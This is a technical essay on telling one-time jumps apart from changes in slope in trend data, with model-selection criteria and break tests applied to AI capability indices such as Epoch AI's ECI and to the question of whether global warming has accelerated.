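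A hinge fit also puts the change too early. Keep the old line fixed, and let least squares choose the breakpoint as well. If the fitted line starts to climb at a time e before the jump, the amount of the squared gap that it accounts for is

3 × J² × (W²/2 + e × W)² / (W + e)³

This is largest when e = W/2, so the fitted change comes half a window before the real one, which is six months early with a year of readings and a full year early with two. The fitted line is too high just before the jump, too low just after it, and too high again at the end. The extra slope is 0.89 × J/W, so with a year of data a 5-point jump looks like a speed-up of 4.4 points a year that began six months before the jump. As readings accumulate, the fitted date keeps moving earlier if the change was a jump, but stays the same if the slope really changed.

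US death statistics give a clear example of a jump that can look like a steeper slope. In 1999 the country adopted a new system for coding causes of death. When officials coded the 1996 deaths under both systems, 19% more were attributed to septicaemia, a blood infection, under the new one. Chen, Zeichner and colleagues (2020), in *The Joinpoint-Jump and Joinpoint-Comparability Ratio Model for Trend Analysis*, fitted connected lines to the death rate and found a rise of 9.95% a year starting in 1996, more than two years before the codes changed. When they added a jump term, the rise was 1.7% a year and the estimated jump was 25%.

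Ignoring a jump can hide a change in slope too. For melanoma, a switch to new codes lowered the number of recorded deaths by about 3%. A hinge fit without a jump term showed a flat trend in the death rate from 1992 to 2014. Adding the jump term showed the rate rising by 0.5% a year until 2009 and then falling by 1.2% a year.

Adding a jump term isn't always safe, however. The National Cancer Institute's *Jump Model and Comparability Ratio Model* warns that if the slope also changes near the jump, the fit may confuse the two. For deaths from mouth and throat cancer among white men, the model estimated a 12% drop at the coding change, when double coding had shown only 4%, and offset the difference with a rise from 1997 to 2002 that the institute considers spurious. The institute also warns against placing a jump close to either end of the data, where the fit may produce a large jump in place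 of a real change in slope. This warning applies to the newest AI models, which are at the end of the data.

### Choosing between the models

The analyst now has four candidates: no change, a jump, a hinge, or both terms. Adding terms always reduces the errors on the data used for the fit, so the best fit alone can't decide. Two common criteria add a charge for each coefficient, and the model with the lowest total wins. When the analyst knows σ, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every model, they are

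AIC = (sum of squared errors)/σ² + 2k

BIC = (sum of squared errors)/σ² + k × log n

where k is the number of coefficients, n the number of readings and log the natural logarithm.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is designed to pick the model expected to predict new data most accurately. A useless coefficient fits some of the noise, which on average lowers the first term by 1 on the existing data but raises it by 1 on new data from the same period. The penalty of 2 per coefficient makes up this difference. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is designed to pick the most probable candidate, assuming all were equally likely beforehand. Its penalty grows with the number of readings and exceeds AIC's from eight readings onwards. A useless coefficient gets past AIC about 16% of the time, and past BIC about 10% of the time with 16 readings and 3% with 100.

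In the earlier example, there are twelve readings before the breakpoint and four after it that lie 4.25 to 8 points above the old line. Compared with no change, a hinge improves the AIC by 9.6, a jump by 8.9 and both terms by 8.8. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, give a formula for turning BIC scores into probabilities, in which each model's weight is e^(−Δ/2) and Δ is its distance from the best score. Here the formula gives 45% for the hinge, 33% for the jump, 21% for both and less than 1% for no change. Reporting only that the hinge scores best would hide how close the jump is.

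Shi and colleagues used BIC to choose a model for 362 years of temperatures from central England, rejecting AIC because it often finds too many changes. In the model they chose, both the level and the slope change in the late 1980s. They also warn that a series of jumps can look like a steady trend. Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford (2017), in *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty*, give the example of a rotating bacterium, where an earlier analysis had split periods of smooth rotation into many short flat steps. Since the frontier record rises in steps, a model with enough jumps will always fit it well. Maidstone and colleagues note that the usual BIC penalty for a change in slope is 2 × log n, twice the penalty for one coefficient.

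AIC and BIC can both favour a model that the data can't support. In their study of 42,633 Dutch pupils during the school closures of 2020 and 2021, van Leeuwen and colleagues fitted four versions of the regression to maths scores. The estimated change in the pace of learning was −7.3, −1.5, +24.8 and +38.5. Both criteria favoured the last version, which they call very unstable. With 321,775 observations, even tiny improvements in fit could far outweigh BIC's penalty of about 13 per coefficient, but there were only three test dates after the first closure. The sign flipped when the model let the old trend curve, so the estimate depended on what the model assumed pupils would have learned without the closures.

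A more direct test is to set aside the latest readings, fit every candidate model to the earlier ones and compare the forecasts with what happened. The readings set aside have to be the latest because almost any model can easily fill a gap in the middle of a series. This measures how well each model predicts later readings, including their rate of change, while AIC and BIC score the fit over the period that the readings already cover.

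Suppose the imaginary index stands at 100 and then jumps by 5 points. A hinge fit to the first year of readings forecasts 135 at the end of the second year, but the actual score is 125. If the rate doubles instead, a jump-only fit treats the first year's average gap of 5 points as the jump and forecasts 125, but the actual score is 140. Both errors are at least 10 points, so readings accurate to 2 points would easily reveal them. The regression with both terms is right on average in either case, but with only four readings its forecast has a standard error of 5 points. The correct single-term model will usually forecast better, but nobody can tell at the end of the first year which one is correct.

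## What if the date of the change is not known in advance?

The thresholds for the jump and the change in slope assume that the analyst fixed the breakpoint before looking at the scores. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for that case in 1960. It compares one line through the whole series with separate lines before and after the known date. This is the same as the joint test of a jump and a change in slope described earlier.

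People who study AI trends usually notice an upward bend in the data and then look for the release where it began, rather than choosing the date in advance.

### Searching for the date

An analyst who tests every date and reports the largest statistic has many chances to exceed a threshold meant for a single date. In a long series with no change, the largest statistic from the middle 70% of dates exceeds 3.84, the 5% threshold for one term, roughly a third of the time.

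Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, trace the solution to Richard Quandt, who proposed in 1960 that the largest statistic should itself be the test. Using it requires knowing how large that maximum gets by chance, and Donald Andrews worked this out in general form in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, recalculated the 5% thresholds from 100,000 simulations:

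| Terms tested | One date, fixed in advance | Best date in the middle 70% | Best date in the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump or change in slope | 3.79 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
| Both | 5.97 | 11.72 | 12.80 |

The simulated thresholds for a fixed date are very close to the exact values, 3.84 and 5.99. If the date is fixed in advance, a statistic of 8.68 would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. In the earlier example, where four readings lay 4.25 to 8 points above the old line, adding both terms lowered the sum of squared errors by 12.8. That is more than twice the threshold for a known date but only just above the threshold for a date found by searching.

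Even 11.72 may be too low for a capability trend, because Andrews's thresholds assume a long series and a regression without a time trend. Analysts of trends therefore often simulate their own thresholds. They generate thousands of artificial series with no change in them, run the same search on each, and see how large the biggest statistic usually gets.

The search also has to leave out dates near either end of the series, where there are too few readings on one side to fit a line. Andrews recommends leaving out 15% at each end when the researcher has no better information, according to the manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, a command that runs the test. For a record that runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the end of November 2026, with evenly spaced releases, 15% is between six and seven months, so the test could not place a change later than about May 2026.

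The estimated date is uncertain, especially when the change is small. Casini and Perron report that the usual confidence intervals are then too narrow, and that the method with the most accurate coverage sometimes gives an interval as long as the whole series.

### More than one change

A temporary speed-up has two breakpoints, one where the rate rises and one where it falls back. Casini and Perron warn that a test for a single break can easily miss two breaks when the first and last stretches are alike. When the average level of a series changes several times, a search for one break will find one of the true dates, given enough data. This isn't guaranteed for breaks in a straight-line trend, so a trend line with one bend, fitted to a temporary speed-up, may bend at a date when nothing happened.

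Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for finding several breaks in 1998, which *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes as the most widely used strategy. For a given number of breaks, the method finds the dates that minimize the total squared error. Trying every combination would take too long, since there are 156,849 ways to place three breaks among 100 readings. But all of those combinations use the same 5,050 possible segments, so the software fits each segment once and then finds the combination with the smallest total error.

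To decide how many breaks there are, the analyst tests for one more break inside each existing segment and stops when the fit improves no more than it would by chance. This can stop too early, because one break may not look significant until the fit includes another. Casini and Perron therefore recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of any number up to about five.

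Other fields use algorithms that don't need a separate test for each extra break. PELT (pruned exact linear time), which Rebecca Killick and colleagues published in 2012, minimises the total squared error plus a fixed penalty for each change. It goes through the readings in order and stores the lowest such total up to each one. At each reading, it considers the earlier dates at which the latest segment could have started and permanently drops any that can no longer be part of the best solution. This makes it fast enough for very long series. Hinge fits need a different algorithm, because standard PELT calculates each segment's error separately and so can't force neighbouring lines to meet.

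Bayesian online detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay introduced in 2007, updates the probability of a change after every reading. It tracks how long ago the last change happened. Each new reading either continues the current stretch or starts a new one, and the algorithm weighs these possibilities by how well each predicts the reading.

Suppose the old line is known, each reading has a typical error of 2 points, and there is a 5% chance of a jump before each reading, with a typical size of 10 points in either direction. If one reading is 5 points above the line, the probability that a jump has happened rises to only 17%, because a large error is still more likely. If the next reading is also 5 points above the line, the probability rises to 78%. Both results depend on the assumed 5% chance.

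### Detectors built for averages

Many changepoint programs look for shifts in an average. If the series has a trend, they keep adding shifts to follow the slope, because no constant average fits for long. *Good Practices and Common Pitfalls in Climate Time Series Changepoint Techniques* (Lund, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2023) lists this as a common mistake in climate research. Shi and colleagues demonstrated it on central England temperatures, where a detector for averages found seven shifts, the last few forming a rising staircase. They then generated 500 artificial series with a steady warming trend and no staircase. The model with a trend had the better BIC in only 18% of them.

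One remedy is to subtract the old trend line from the readings and search the differences, called residuals, for a change. A jump shifts their average, and a change in slope makes them drift steadily. The analyst has to fit the old line to the early data alone. If it is fitted to the whole series, an increase in slope tilts the line, and the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle.

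The other remedy is to look for the jump in the successive gains described earlier, which have a constant average when the trend is steady. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) uses these gains to find and remove large jumps, which stand out as outliers.

### Noise around a line and permanent shocks

All of these tests need an assumption about what happens after a reading lands above the trend. If the trend is a fixed line and each reading has its own error, then

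y_t = a + b × t + e_t

where e_t is the error at time t. A reading 5 points too high tells us nothing about the next one. On an index that gains 10 points a year, if the line stands at 100 today and the reading is 105, the best forecast for next year is still 110.

The alternative is that each surprise becomes part of the level from which the series continues:

y_t = y_(t−1) + b + e_t

The best forecast is then 115, because nothing pulls the series back to the old line. Economists say such a series has a unit root. Every release produces a permanent jump, usually a small one, and a large one can occasionally occur without a special cause.

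Earlier research had concluded that most US economic series were full of permanent shocks. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, suspected that a few real breaks in otherwise steady trends had created this impression. Perron modeled three kinds of break: a jump in the level, a change in the growth rate, and both at once. After allowing for a jump at the 1929 stock market crash, and for a change in slope after the 1973 oil shock in postwar output, Perron found that most of the series looked like noise around a broken trend line, with the crash and the oil shock as the only permanent shocks.

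Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews replied in 1992 that Perron had treated 1929 and 1973 as known in advance, although economists single out those years partly because of what output did then. They searched each series for the date that gave the strongest evidence against permanent shocks, and raised the threshold for that evidence to allow for the search. Much of Perron's evidence no longer met the threshold. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*, which also allowed for the choice of date, could not rule out permanent shocks for five of seven countries.

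Someone who tests for a break at the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024 is in much the same position as Perron. The models came from a new way of training, which is a reason to choose that date independent of the scores, but the scores also helped make the date famous.

Capability scores probably contain both noise, such as a lucky benchmark result, and permanent shocks, such as a better training method, which lasts because later models keep using it.

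The difference greatly affects how quickly a faster rate can be detected. In the earlier example, with an error of 2 points in each quarterly reading, the standard error of the change in slope was 3.6 points per year one year after the break and 1.4 after two. If each 2-point surprise instead shifts the level permanently, the best estimate is the average gain after the break minus the average gain before it, with a standard error of 4.6 after one year and 3.7 after two. A doubling from 10 to 20 points per year is then only 2.7 standard errors from zero after two years, instead of seven.

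Casini and Perron describe trend tests that work under either assumption. One test calculates the evidence for a change in slope separately from the levels and the gains, then averages the two results with weights that depend on which kind of noise the data resemble.

### The December 2025 break in TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) looked for a break in the trend of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. The model under test chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models on eight tasks and fitted trends to the 17 that were at the frontier when they came out.

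They tested every release date with at least three models on each side, fitting separate lines to the logarithm of the multiplier before and after it and calculating Chow's F-statistic. The largest value was 26.5, for the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and has doubled every 3.0 months since. Testing many dates makes a large value more likely to appear by chance, so they repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series, each made from a single straight line plus resampled errors. Fewer than 0.1% of these series produced a value as high as 26.5.

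They estimated the uncertainty by resampling tasks and runs 1,000 times. With the break fixed at 11 December, the 95% interval for the new doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months. When they chose the date separately in each resample, the interval widened to 1.7 to 5.0 months. The break fell at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of resamples, and at GPT-5.4, about three months later, in another 20%. The size of the change is more certain than its date, since even the slow end of the wider interval, 5.0 months, is shorter than 6.6 months, the fast end of the interval for the old doubling time.

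The two fitted lines don't have to meet, so the fit allows for a jump, and there may have been one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a multiplier of 0.12, and GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, has a multiplier of 0.28. The old trend would have produced a rise of only about 3% in that time. However, the intervals for the two models overlap, and GPT-5.4 reached only 0.21. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a hinge fit, which makes the lines meet and so turns any jump into extra slope. Its median doubling time was 2.5 months, against 2.7 for the separate lines. A small upward jump would shorten the hinge fit's doubling time in this way, but the 0.2-month difference is well within the uncertainty.

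A one-time jump alone can't explain the gains that followed. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the paper, has a multiplier of 2.30, about three doublings above GPT-5.2, which came out less than eleven months earlier. The old rate would have produced less than one doubling in that time. With under a year of data after the break, the faster rate could still be temporary.

The same runs give a different result on the performance multiplier, which compares final scores and ignores computing time. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The largest F-statistic was 7.2, again at GPT-5.2, and a value that high came up by chance in 12% of the simulations. Andrews's published table is too lenient for 17 models and a time trend. Its threshold of 11.72 corresponds to an F-statistic of 5.9, because F divides by the number of terms, so someone using the table would have announced a second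 break.

Opus 5.5's final results were only 14% better than the experts', even though it needed less than half their computing time to match them. When scores are rising slowly, a small improvement in the final score can save a lot of computing time, so final scores and time savings need not speed up together. The compute multiplier also combines three reference points (GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0) into one scale, and an error in combining them could create a false break in the trend. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by comparing every model directly with the experts, and the break still appeared in at least 91% of resamples.

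The simulations assume noise around a straight line, so the reported probability doesn't account for permanent shocks. Rejecting a single line also doesn't show that the rate changed on one particular day. The residuals from the single line are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, a pattern that a gradual acceleration would also produce.

### Has global warming sped up?

Climate scientists face the same problem with a much longer record. Global temperature has risen fairly steadily since the 1970s, at about 0.2°C a decade, and several recent years were exceptionally hot. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) fitted a hinge to the data since 1970, chose its date from the data, and used simulations to set the significance thresholds. With the raw temperatures, the change in slope fell short of 95% confidence. This agrees with the earlier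 analysis that Grantham and colleagues cite, despite the extra year of data.

They then estimated and subtracted the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and variations in the sun's output. In the adjusted data, the hinge was significant with over 99% confidence in all five temperature records, with a break in 2013 or 2014. Without the data from 2023 and 2024, it reached 95% confidence in only two of the five.

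A curve that bends upwards gradually also fit better than the straight line, with over 98% confidence, but it gives a current rate of 0.25 to 0.29°C a decade, while the hinge gives 0.34 to 0.42°C. Foster and Rahmstorf point out that a significant result rules out the straight line but doesn't confirm the alternative. They prefer the hinge for estimating the current rate because it agrees better with straight lines fitted to successive ten-year windows. A hinge can't show a jump, so their test doesn't separate a faster rate from a one-time rise in temperature.

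In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) calls the methods generally sound but objects that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact. Nobody knows precisely how much warming El Niño contributed in a given year, and including that uncertainty would weaken the result. Lenssen also compared the 13 years from 2000 to 2012 with the following 13 years in a set of climate-model simulations. The average trend rose from 0.18 to 0.30°C a decade, but individual simulations varied so much that the two ranges overlapped. Natural variation can therefore hide a real acceleration of that size for more than a decade. Lenssen argues that a trustworthy forecast of the future rate requires knowing what is driving the acceleration, which Foster and Rahmstorf's analysis does not identify.

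## Did reasoning models bring a jump, a faster rate, or both?

Reasoning models probably brought both a jump and a faster rate. In Epoch AI's data, the record ECI score jumps by about 5 points when the first reasoning models appear and then climbs faster than before. The size of the jump varies little with the method used, but the new rate is anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2 times the old one, mainly because the old rate is hard to estimate. Epoch AI has analysed the change four times, but only its two analyses from 2026 looked for a jump as well as a change in rate.

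### Looking for a bend

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon an index like the ECI would show a sudden speed-up. A typical simulation had 600 models released over ten years and 30 benchmarks that got steadily harder. After a certain date, progress was two, four or eight times as fast as before. Each model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and its capability was estimated from those scores alone. They then fitted a trend with one breakpoint, estimated the breakpoint's date from the data, and counted a speed-up as detected once the ratio of the new slope to the old passed a threshold.

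In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months. The quarterly readings in the earlier example needed about a year, but the simulations had sixty models a year, and the noise in each was only about a tenth of a year's progress. The method also looked for a slope ratio above a threshold, which is weaker evidence than a statistically significant change. It reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average even when the simulated progress was perfectly steady.

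None of the simulated records contained a jump, because the formula that generates them changes only the rate at which capability grows, without sudden rises in its level. The simulations therefore measure false alarms when nothing happens, but not how often the method would mistake a one-time rise for a faster rate.

On the real scores, the method put the breakpoint in April 2024, with a slope 1.95 times as steep afterwards. This is just under the method's threshold of 2, so it does not count as a detection. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7.

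In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a hinge to the ECI itself. The data covered 149 models since December 2021, 17 of which set records. Epoch AI tried 5,000 breakpoints and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 a year after it, a ratio of 1.85. The hinge had a better AIC than a single straight line, 43.6 against 48.8. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, the hinge had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and BIC in about 80%.

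The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the breakpoint runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending before o1-preview and o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024. But a hinge fit places the change too early if the record jumped, so the interval doesn't establish that the speed-up began before reasoning models existed.

### The same 17 scores with a jump

In the table, the AIC values for the straight line and the hinge are Epoch AI's. The two fits with a jump, which Epoch AI left out, are separate calculations from the 17 scores it published for its hinge fit, with the breakpoint set at 12 September 2024.

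| Fit | Points a year before | Points a year after | Jump | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10.9 | 10.9 | none | 48.8 |
| Hinge at 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | none | 43.6 |
| Jump only | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 44.2 |
| Jump and new slope | 8.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 43.0 |

When the typical error of a reading is unknown, AIC is n × log(E/n) + 2k, where E is the sum of squared errors. For the model with a jump and a new slope, E is 133, so the AIC is 17 × log(133/17) + 2 × 4 = 43.0. The same formula reproduces Epoch AI's figure for the straight line.

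The three fits that allow a change are practically tied. Epoch AI counted the hinge's breakpoint as a coefficient because it had searched for the date. Counting the date as a coefficient in the fits with a jump would add 2 to each of their scores, which still wouldn't separate the three clearly. So at the end of 2025, a one-time jump of 7 points explained the record about as well as a near doubling of the rate.

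The oldest scores are part of the problem. About 123 of the 133 units of squared error come from models released before September 2024. Gopher and GLaM, two Google models released five days apart in December 2021, differ by 5 points. Epoch AI advised caution with scores from before 2023.

One record may also have the wrong date. The December data list Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. The September 2026 data list two versions, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. If the record belonged to the September version, the December analysis dated it four months early, which would have helped move the breakpoint towards the spring.

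### Forecasting models that came later

In April 2026, Epoch AI stopped requiring the two lines to meet. It compared eight curves: a straight line, a line with at most one bend, a pair of unconnected lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), and five curves that bend upwards. The most extreme of the five is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted all eight to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a maths index it built from several benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

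Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they forecast later scores. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024, predicted the later scores, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process to the end of the data. Before seeing the results, it chose the error over the next six months as its main measure. It also dropped the data points one at a time to check whether the ranking of the curves depended on any single model.

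The pair of unconnected lines fit best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump, then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. On each measure alone, several upward-bending curves fit about as well. The acceleration is therefore better established than its shape, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't pin down a precise growth rate.

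The test favours the pair of lines because they use labels that people gave the models in hindsight, whereas the bend in the single line is estimated from the scores. The three measures are also not fully independent confirmations of the result, since the ECI includes several of the same mathematics benchmarks and closely tracks the time horizon.

### More frequent releases

A steady trend can seem to jump if companies start to release models more often. Suppose the best model inside the labs improves by a steady 10 points a year. With one release a year, the best public model is on average six months old and 5 points behind. With a release every two months, it is on average one month old and less than 1 point behind. A chart of the best public score on each day would therefore gain about 4 extra points during the switch. That is almost the size of the jump that reasoning models seem to have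 caused.

Releases became more frequent in these years. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held the lead for a year, and the longest lead after that was o1's, at a little over three months.

To guard against this, Epoch AI used a daily record with values filled in between releases. This was one of four versions of the data, along with the frontier record itself, the best score on each day without filling in, and the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The results were similar in all four. More frequent releases also can't explain a gap that keeps growing, because the delay can't fall below zero.

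### How much was the jump?

Epoch AI's Alexander Barry updated the analysis on 1 September 2026 by fitting two straight lines. One covers 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The other covers 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Each model had the highest score among models of its kind when it came out. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, while non-reasoning models gained 6.

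The update doesn't give the size of the jump, but we can calculate it from the tables, which list the height of each line week by week. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at about 132.6, so the jump is about 4.7 points.

The reasoning line gains 24.65 points in the 635 days to 9 June 2026, or 14.2 points a year. The other line gains 12.38 points in 707 days, or 6.4 points a year. The 4.7-point jump equals almost nine months of progress at that old rate (4.7 / 6.4 = 0.73 years). The gap between the lines grows by 7.8 points a year (14.2 − 6.4), so the faster rate adds another 4.7 points in about seven months.

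| Date | Old line | Old line plus jump | Reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 137.3 |
| 12 September 2025 | 139.0 | 143.7 | 151.5 |
| 9 June 2026 | 143.7 | 148.4 | 162.0 |

By June 2026, the reasoning line is 18.2 points above the old line, with 4.7 points from the jump and 13.5 from the steeper slope. If reasoning models had brought only a jump, the best model would have scored about 148, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-setting reasoning model on that date starts at 158.9. These figures aren't directly comparable with the newest scores, because Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index in November 2026.

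With only 23 models, chance could account for some of these results. The usual formulas give standard errors of about 1 point for the jump and 1.3 points a year for the difference in slope, so both effects are several standard errors from zero. But those formulas are valid only if each model's error is independent and the old trend was a straight line, and the second assumption is doubtful.

### One model and the old rate

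GPT-4 accounts for almost all the scatter around the non-reasoning line. It scored about 3 points above the line in March 2023, and the non-reasoning record then barely moved for almost a year. From February 2024 to February 2025, it rose 11 points, from 126.5 to 137.6. The nine models after GPT-4 all lie within a point of a single straight line.

Leaving GPT-4 out and refitting the line to the other nine scores gives the following results. Epoch AI didn't publish this variant.

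| | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate (points a year) | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Jump on 12 September 2024 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Slope ratio | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| June 2026 forecast from a jump alone | 148.4 | 156.0 |

The jump barely changes, but most of the speed-up disappears. Some speed-up remains, because a jump alone falls 6 points short of the reasoning line in June 2026.

The old rate is uncertain in both columns. The 6.4 estimate is too low if GPT-4 was an outlier, and the 10.8 estimate, which leaves GPT-4 out, is too high if the flat year after GPT-4 was a real slowdown. Older scores also suggest that 10.8 is too high as a long-run pace. A line that steep, extended back to March 2022, would put the best model at about 105, but GPT-3.5 scored 118.6. The December analysis found a rate of 8.3, which lies between the two estimates and would make the slope ratio about 1.7, although the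 two analyses used different versions of the index.

### The comparison group

Five of the ten non-reasoning models came out after o1-mini, so both kinds of model were being released for five and a half months. A simple before-and-after study lacks this overlap. If benchmarks had become easier in autumn 2024, non-reasoning models would have benefited too. A kink in the scale can't explain the jump either, because both kinds of model scored in the same range. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, scored 137.6, slightly above o1-mini.

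The overlap shows the jump clearly, but the difference in pace less clearly. Here is how far each of the five models fell below the reasoning line on its release date.

| Non-reasoning model | Release date | Points below the reasoning line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2024 | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 October 2024 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 5.6 |
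| Gemini 2.0 Flash (new version) | 5 February 2025 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 6.2 |

According to the two fitted lines, the gap should have widened from 4.7 to 8.3 points over this period. It did widen, but GPT-4.5 was only 6.2 points behind.

The comparison may understate what changed, because non-reasoning models may also have benefited from some of the changes developers made in those months, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning. If so, they are a poor guide to what would have happened without those changes.

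Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so there are no later non-reasoning models to compare against. By June 2026, the old trend line is therefore a 15-month extrapolation. Non-reasoning models in these data also never scored above 138, so the index alone can't rule out that its scale stretches at higher levels and makes later progress look faster. Checking for that requires a measure with a different scale, such as the time horizon.

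### Did the change begin before o1?

The two lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and the gap grows by 7.8 points a year, so extended backwards they cross about seven months earlier, in early February 2024. We would therefore expect a hinge fit to put the change around April 2024 even if nothing happened until September 2024.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts the date as accurate and argues that the break came before o1 because of a broader shift, with more investment in reinforcement learning and better post-training. On this view, reasoning models were only the most visible part of that shift. The hinge's date is weak support for this, for the reason just given.

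The scores themselves are better support. Between February and June 2024, before any reasoning model had come out, four models set records, raising the top score by 3.5 points in 112 days, or about 11 points a year. But four models in four months is a short run, and the record hadn't moved at all in the year before, so part of that pace may be ordinary progress resuming after an outlier.

### The benchmark that showed no change

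WeirdML tests how well models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, such as recognising shapes from scattered points or predicting the results of chess games. Epoch AI found that a single straight line, with no jump or change in slope, gave the best forecasts of progress on this benchmark. It suggested that the set-up might be responsible, because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent reinforcement learning. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

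Håvard Tveit Ihle, who created the benchmark, reached a similar result with a different method in *WeirdML Time Horizons*. Ihle asked four AI models to estimate how long a typical human researcher would need for each of the 17 tasks, and used the answers to convert WeirdML scores into time horizons. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. Ihle saw no kink in the trend in 2024, but had only a couple of models from before then. The absolute times are unreliable, since Ihle's own estimates for three of the tasks were 3 to 8 times shorter than the AI models' estimates.

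The earliest results show no jump in the average score, but with so few tasks, one failure can hide a jump. On the six tasks in the first version, the *WeirdML Benchmark* page gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from October 2024, an average of 50.9%, against 48.8% for o1-preview. o1-preview was ahead on five of the tasks, but on the other, classifying handwritten digits with only 26 labelled examples, it scored 36% and Claude scored 80%. Without that task, the averages are 51.4% for o1-preview and 45.1% for Claude. o1-preview also had only five runs per task, against at least fifteen for the others, because it cost so much to run.

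*Agentic WeirdML* provides evidence about Epoch AI's explanation. In this variant, the model can explore the training data and test its code on a graphics processor before submitting, though it still gets only five submissions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 76.4% to 87.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 84.9% to 88.3%, so the restrictions hold models back by different amounts. But both models date from April 2026, so their scores can't show whether the trend without those restrictions would have changed slope in 2024. Testing that would require running older models in the new set-up too.

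The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on skills whose results are harder to check. The ECI can't show by itself whether this happened, because it gives each model a single number.

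### A second wave that could run out

The evidence for a faster rate comes mostly from the later reasoning models. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the record rose by 7.6 points in 294 days, or 9.5 points a year, which is close to the rate of non-reasoning models during 2024. The data up to that point fit a two-stage jump from o1-mini and o1, followed by a return to roughly the old pace. From GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record then rose by 12.2 points in 245 days, or 18 points a year.

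Splitting the series at GPT-5 Pro exaggerates the contrast between the earlier and later rates, because GPT-5 Pro lies about 2 points below the fitted line. Splitting it one record later, at Google's Gemini 3 Pro, gives about 11 points a year before the split and 17 after. With either split, a single line at 14 points a year averages a slower period and a faster one, and the data looked less like a one-time jump in mid-2026 than they had a year earlier.

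Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead expected reasoning to bring a temporary speed-up, after which only another breakthrough could keep progress going. In their model, the time horizon is the product of the underlying model's ability and a boost from reasoning. Each follows an S-curve, improving quickly at first and then levelling off. They fitted this to 15 record-setting AI models from METR's data and found that the underlying ability had passed its point of fastest growth in November 2024, and that the reasoning boost would do so in June 2026.

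They also fitted a single S-curve to the same horizons and put its midpoint in June 2025, when the best models had horizons of around 100 minutes. The curve would therefore level off at about twice that, roughly 200 minutes. It fitted the past data far better than steady doubling did, but the comparison favours it because they measured errors in minutes, which gives the few longest horizons the most weight. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in their data, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, though the interval ran from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours.

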